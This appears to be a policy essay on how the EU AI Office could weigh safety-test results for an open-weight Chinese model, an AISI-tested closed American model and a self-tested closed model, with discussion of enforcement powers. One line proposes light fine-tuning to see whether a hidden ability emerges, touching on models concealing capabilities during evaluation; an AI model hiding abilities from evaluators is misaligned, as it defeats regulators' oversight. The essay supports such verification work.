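When a Chinese company publishes its model's weights, the AI Office should largely ignore where the company ran its tests, because it can check the results itself. It can rent a server, rerun a random sample of the tests, write some new exercises, and see whether a little extra training brings out a hidden ability. If the results hold up, they should count as much as results from Paris. The main worry is that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the AI Office should ask for a private copy before release.

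Another is an American company with a closed model that AISI has tested. The AI Office should rely on AISI's measurements but judge for itself whether the model is safe enough for Europe. It should ask for the exact version, the settings and the transcripts, including those of failed runs. It can then focus its own testing on what AISI left out, such as how the public version behaves in European languages. It should stop relying on the results after any update that could change them, and occasionally repeat one of AISI's tests to check that its trust is still justified.

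The last company also has a closed model, but only its own staff have tested it. The AI Office should treat their reassuring result as provisional. It could have believed them if they had reported a dangerous ability, since a developer has little reason to invent one. California's penalties for false statements make an outright lie less likely, but they don't make the testing more thorough.

The FDA could refuse such evidence, and the company then couldn't sell its drug. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so if it rejects the evidence and does nothing else, the model stays on sale. It therefore has to demand more information and, if that isn't enough, test the model itself. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is punishable even if the developer has broken no other rule. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office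 can't go further than fines. But Tech Policy Press lists removal from the market among the office's powers, and the Commission's July regulation allows temporary restrictions in urgent cases.

The AI Office has too few staff to examine every model this closely. It should have most of its staff test the third model, because anyone can check the Chinese model and AISI has already examined the other one.
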